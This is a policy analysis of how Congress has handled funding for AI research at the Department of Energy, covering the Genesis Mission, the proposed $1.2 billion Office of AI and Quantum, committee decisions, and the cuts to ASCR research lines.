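Congress broadly supports AI research at DOE. It has argued mostly about which part of the department should control the money and what other research should be cut back to make room for it. In 2026 the dispute centered on a $1.2 billion request for a new Office of AI and Quantum (AIQ), more than the President sought for all of ASCR.

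### The 2024 proposals

In July 2024, under the Biden administration, DOE proposed a program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) to prepare the laboratories' data for training AI, build larger AI computers and develop models for science and national security. The same month, Senators Joe Manchin (I-WV), who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski (R-AK) introduced the Department of Energy AI Act to authorize the program. Their bill called for $2.4 billion a year for five years. That annual amount was more than twice ASCR's budget at the time.

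As an authorization bill, FASST would have permitted the program and suggested how much to spend on it, but appropriators would still have decided each year how much money it got. They had little to spare because a 2023 budget deal limited growth in nondefense spending to 1% in FY2025. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, with neither chamber having passed it or voted it down. Manchin left the Senate that month, and the next administration took up much of the same agenda under another name.

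These details of FASST and the bill, and the terms of the $150 million described below, are uncited and should be checked against the original texts before use.

### The 2025 law and the Genesis Mission

Congress first provided dedicated money in July 2025, through Public Law 119-21, a large tax and spending act. Republicans passed it by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures with a simple majority. The act gave DOE $150 million to make laboratory data usable for AI and to begin work on AI models for science, about a sixteenth of the amount the 2024 bill would have authorized for one year.

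DOE used the law to launch the American Science Cloud (AmSC), a planned platform linking the laboratories' computers, data and AI models, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which develops scientific models with industry. By April 2026 DOE had announced $40 million for AmSC, according to Zhang. The $150 million was available only until 30 September 2026, so new commitments have to come from annual appropriations. The leadership facilities will bear some of the cost, because DOE's FY2027 plans for both Argonne and Oak Ridge include work for AmSC.

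The Genesis Mission is much broader. According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (Babin, 2025), President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which put DOE in the lead, working with the White House science office. An executive order can't appropriate money, and AIQ, the office that coordinates DOE's part of the mission, had no appropriation in FY2026. DOE has therefore had to pay for Genesis work from accounts that Congress set up for other or wider purposes, which caused much of the later dispute.

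The larger sums announced for the Genesis Mission are not appropriations to DOE. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that companies have pledged another $2.5 billion. The companies are giving things like computing time and access to their models, which can't be used to pay for staff or electricity at Oak Ridge.

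### The $1.2 billion request

The FY2027 request would have given AIQ its first budget. DOE wanted the money to run three new AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice), upgrade the laboratories that house them and pay for some quantum computing work.

The administration proposed to take the $1.2 billion from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law instead of asking for new money. Congress had provided those funds for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of hydrogen producers and users. A companion proposal would have moved another $3.5 billion from the same law to power plants that can run at any time, including coal, gas and nuclear plants.

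The House Science Committee instead describes the $1.2 billion as "reallocated" from the Office of Science. That appears to be a mistake, since the White House, the Congressional Research Service and Zhang all trace the money to the infrastructure law. But the request could look like a swap because the Office of Science would lose $1.11 billion while AIQ would gain $1.2 billion. Both report to the under secretary for science, Darío Gil, whose offices would receive a total of $8.38 billion, about 1% more than in FY2026. Although the AI money formally comes from hydrogen, the request as a whole would shift Gil's budget from general science to AI.

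### Seven supercomputers or three?

The White House says in its budget that the $1.2 billion would support "seven AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge, but DOE's request names only three, according to Zhang.

The White House doesn't list its seven machines, but the laboratories announced seven in October 2025, two at Oak Ridge and five at Argonne. If those are the machines it counted, its total includes Discovery, which Oak Ridge is buying through its ordinary ASCR budget. The three machines in DOE's request are therefore a better guide to what AIQ would have funded.

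### What the House and Senate committees did

The House Appropriations Committee left both infrastructure-law transfers out of its bill and provided no money for AIQ. It also left the transfers out of the President's request when it compared that request with its own figures.

Even so, Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, said that the bill supported Genesis. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) described the bill as the Republicans' plan for a department more focused on AI and computing than ever before. The bill would also give ASCR more than the President asked for.

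According to Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, the committee's report "strongly supports" the goals of Genesis but directs DOE to keep Genesis work in line with the original purpose of the programs that pay for it. The committee also wants more detail on the costs of the program and the infrastructure it needs (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). Neither account explicitly explains why the committee left AIQ unfunded. The lack of detail is a more plausible reason than a general objection to reusing infrastructure money, which is unlikely because Congress put $150 million of that money into the Science account in FY2026.

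The House committee also seems to prefer established programs to new offices. The administration requested $10 million for an Office of Fusion, created at about the same time as AIQ. The committee declined that request too, and gave the existing fusion program $45 million more than the President had sought.

The Senate appropriations committee's draft recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson. That is 39% of the $1.2 billion that AIQ would have received as a separate budget, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable. The ceiling limits what the offices may spend on Genesis without guaranteeing that they will spend anything, and it covers more than supercomputers. The senators appear willing to let Genesis continue at a substantial size while protecting the rest of the offices' budgets.

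The House and Senate appropriations committees declined the AIQ request. Wilkinson writes that "both chambers" rejected it, but a final bill could still include some of the money. Until one passes, the stopgap law continues FY2026 funding, which ASCR had and AIQ did not.

### Should AI money go to ASCR or to a new office?

The argument for a separate office is that Genesis has a broader purpose than ASCR, since it is meant to serve DOE's work on energy and nuclear weapons as well as basic science. Genesis also depends on company deals that don't fit the way ASCR usually runs a facility. ASCR's centers give most of their time to projects chosen by scientific review, while half of Lux is for paying users. One office with its own budget could settle priorities among the laboratories and negotiate with companies for all of them.

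The case for ASCR is that it already has the staff and the machine rooms, and AIQ is relying on them for the Genesis computers. When the request came out, ASCR's acting head, Hal Finkel, was leading key parts of the mission with the head of Basic Energy Sciences, another Office of Science program. A new office could add a layer of management without much more expertise.

DOE says the two offices coordinate closely and that ASCR is "core" to the mission. As of April, it had announced no plan to move Office of Science programs into AIQ. That answers the worry that AIQ would absorb ASCR, but it doesn't explain why the money to operate the machines needs a separate account.

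Researchers who use INCITE would probably be better off if the AI funding went to ASCR, since none of the new AI machines has an announced INCITE share. Congress could attach an INCITE requirement to AIQ's funding, but neither committee is known to have proposed one.

One good argument for AIQ, which has little to do with management, is that a separate account would show Congress how much DOE spends on Genesis, at least on the supercomputers. The committees refused to create the account, which left Genesis spread across programs where it is harder to track, so they need ceilings and reporting rules to control it.

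### Does AI displace other research?

The FY2027 request would cut ASCR's research budget by only 3%, but it would change what the budget pays for. The Department of Energy's figures are below.

| ASCR research line | FY2025 enacted ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer science | 76.7 | 85.4 | 50.8 | −41% |
| Applied mathematics | 68.2 | 75.4 | 58.8 | −22% |
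| Computational partnerships | 57.0 | 51.2 | 70.7 | +38% |
| Advanced computing technologies | 105.1 | 120.6 | 142.2 | +18% |

Computer science and applied mathematics would lose a combined $51.2 million. The cuts would more than undo their FY2026 increases, leaving both well below FY2025 levels. The other two lines would gain a combined $41.2 million for joint projects with other sciences, with an emphasis on AI and quantum research, and for work on new hardware such as quantum and robotics testbeds.

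DOE says it is making the cuts because it wants to consolidate several research efforts and plans to move some of them to a "Department-wide AI initiative". It doesn't say how much of the $51.2 million is due to each. This matters to the researchers involved because their work can continue if it moves to another budget but may end if DOE consolidates it.

The committees' refusal to fund AIQ makes this harder to determine. DOE doesn't define the department-wide initiative in its ASCR justification, but AIQ is the obvious candidate to pay for it. If Congress accepted the cuts to ASCR research and gave AIQ nothing, some of the transferred work could lose its old budget without getting a new one. The House bill makes that less likely because it raises ASCR's total above the FY2026 level, but computer science and mathematics could still be cut.

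The cuts could also hurt AI and the supercomputers. Applied mathematicians develop the algorithms that let a simulation run across thousands of nodes, and computer scientists write the software that manages data and keeps programs running. DOE tells Congress that advances in mathematical methods have done at least as much for scientific computing as better hardware has. By that reasoning, the 22% cut to applied mathematics is hard to justify unless most of the work really does continue elsewhere.

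Taxpayers for Common Sense puts the department's total request for AI and machine learning at $1.97 billion, up 122% from the previous year, which implies a previous total of about $890 million. AIQ's $1.2 billion accounts for all of the growth, and without it the request would be about $770 million, a 13% cut. These totals are rough because the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists AI spending at ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, as still to be determined for both FY2026 and FY2027.

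Members of Congress have also objected to the wider cuts. At a House Science Committee hearing on Genesis in December 2025, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, warned that proposed budget cuts and frozen or terminated awards could work against the mission, according to a summary by Nimitz Tech (2025). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, faced similar questions in July 2026. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said total federal research funding was set to decline in 2027.

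The administration replies that AI will make the remaining research more productive. Genesis aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Even if it succeeds, the gains would come later than the cuts and would depend on scientists to run experiments and produce new data. The request would also close DOE's main facility for measuring the atmosphere, which could then supply no new data for AI models.

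Most House appropriators weren't persuaded that science had to shrink. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, offered an amendment to cut the Office of Science to the President's level. It failed on a voice vote after Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chairs the energy and water subcommittee, strongly opposed it, as the American Public Power Association reported. Fleischmann's district includes Oak Ridge. (The association gives the size of the cut as $1.86 billion and Kuo gives $1.4 billion. The gap between the House bill and the request is $1.39 billion, so Kuo's figure is probably right.)

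### Is DOE diverting research money to Genesis?

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported in November that Gil had "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission.

Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diversion. Moving more than $5 million of ASCR's money to AIQ without the appropriations committees' approval would break the law, and there is no public evidence that DOE has done so.

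DOE has much more freedom within a program. It could, for example, invite computer science proposals only on topics that serve Genesis. This would not change ASCR's total or require anyone's permission, but computer scientists working on other topics would have less money to compete for. Gil could then truthfully say that no funds had left the program, even though funds within it had gone to Genesis.

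DOE's budget documents openly describe some of this shift. DOE says its FY2026 applied mathematics funding emphasizes making data ready for AI. For FY2027, it proposes more AI and quantum work in its computational partnerships "in support of the Genesis Mission" and less money for "lower priority research". Asking Congress for such changes is an ordinary part of budgeting. The House committee seems to want to prevent DOE from making them during the year with money that Congress expected it to spend differently.

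The committee's instruction to respect each program's original purpose is aimed at this gap in the rules. Its report also bars DOE from moving money between programs to start new projects, and says DOE should move money only when something unforeseen happens. The Senate's ceiling would be simpler because it would cap the total, but DOE would have to decide which spending counts as Genesis. That is difficult when the same AI software might serve both a Genesis project and an ordinary one.

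The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much money has changed purpose. The House committee's request for more detail on costs suggests that appropriators don't know either. A table showing Genesis spending by program, and how the same money was used in FY2025, would answer most of the question.

### The case for more money

Gil has responded to the committees by asking for more money. He told Wilkinson in November that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having as much impact as it should. He described Genesis as a ten-year effort that can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own, and said he had spent months briefing members of both parties and showing them demonstrations. He also pointed to growing outside interest in the mission, whose consortium of companies, universities and other organizations had grown from about 40 members in July to around 70.

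That interest shows that organizations want to take part, but it is little help in estimating how much public money the mission needs. Gil's case would be stronger with the cost estimates that the House committee requested.

The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents universities, scientific societies and companies, wants Congress to increase funding for the whole Office of Science instead. Its target of $9.5 billion (also uncited) is $1.1 billion above the FY2026 level, an increase nearly as large as the AIQ request. This would let DOE expand AI work without cutting other fields, but the target is almost $1 billion more than even the House committee was willing to provide.

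Congress could also give Genesis a firmer legal basis by passing an authorization law like the 2024 bill. A later president could revoke the executive order, but a law would remain in force. It could also specify AIQ's role, its reporting duties and who gets to use its computers. The House Science Committee would handle much of that work. Ross told the December hearing that the mission needed strong support and organization to succeed, so at least some of the committee's Democrats may be open to such a law, though they would probably raise their objections to the research cuts during negotiations.
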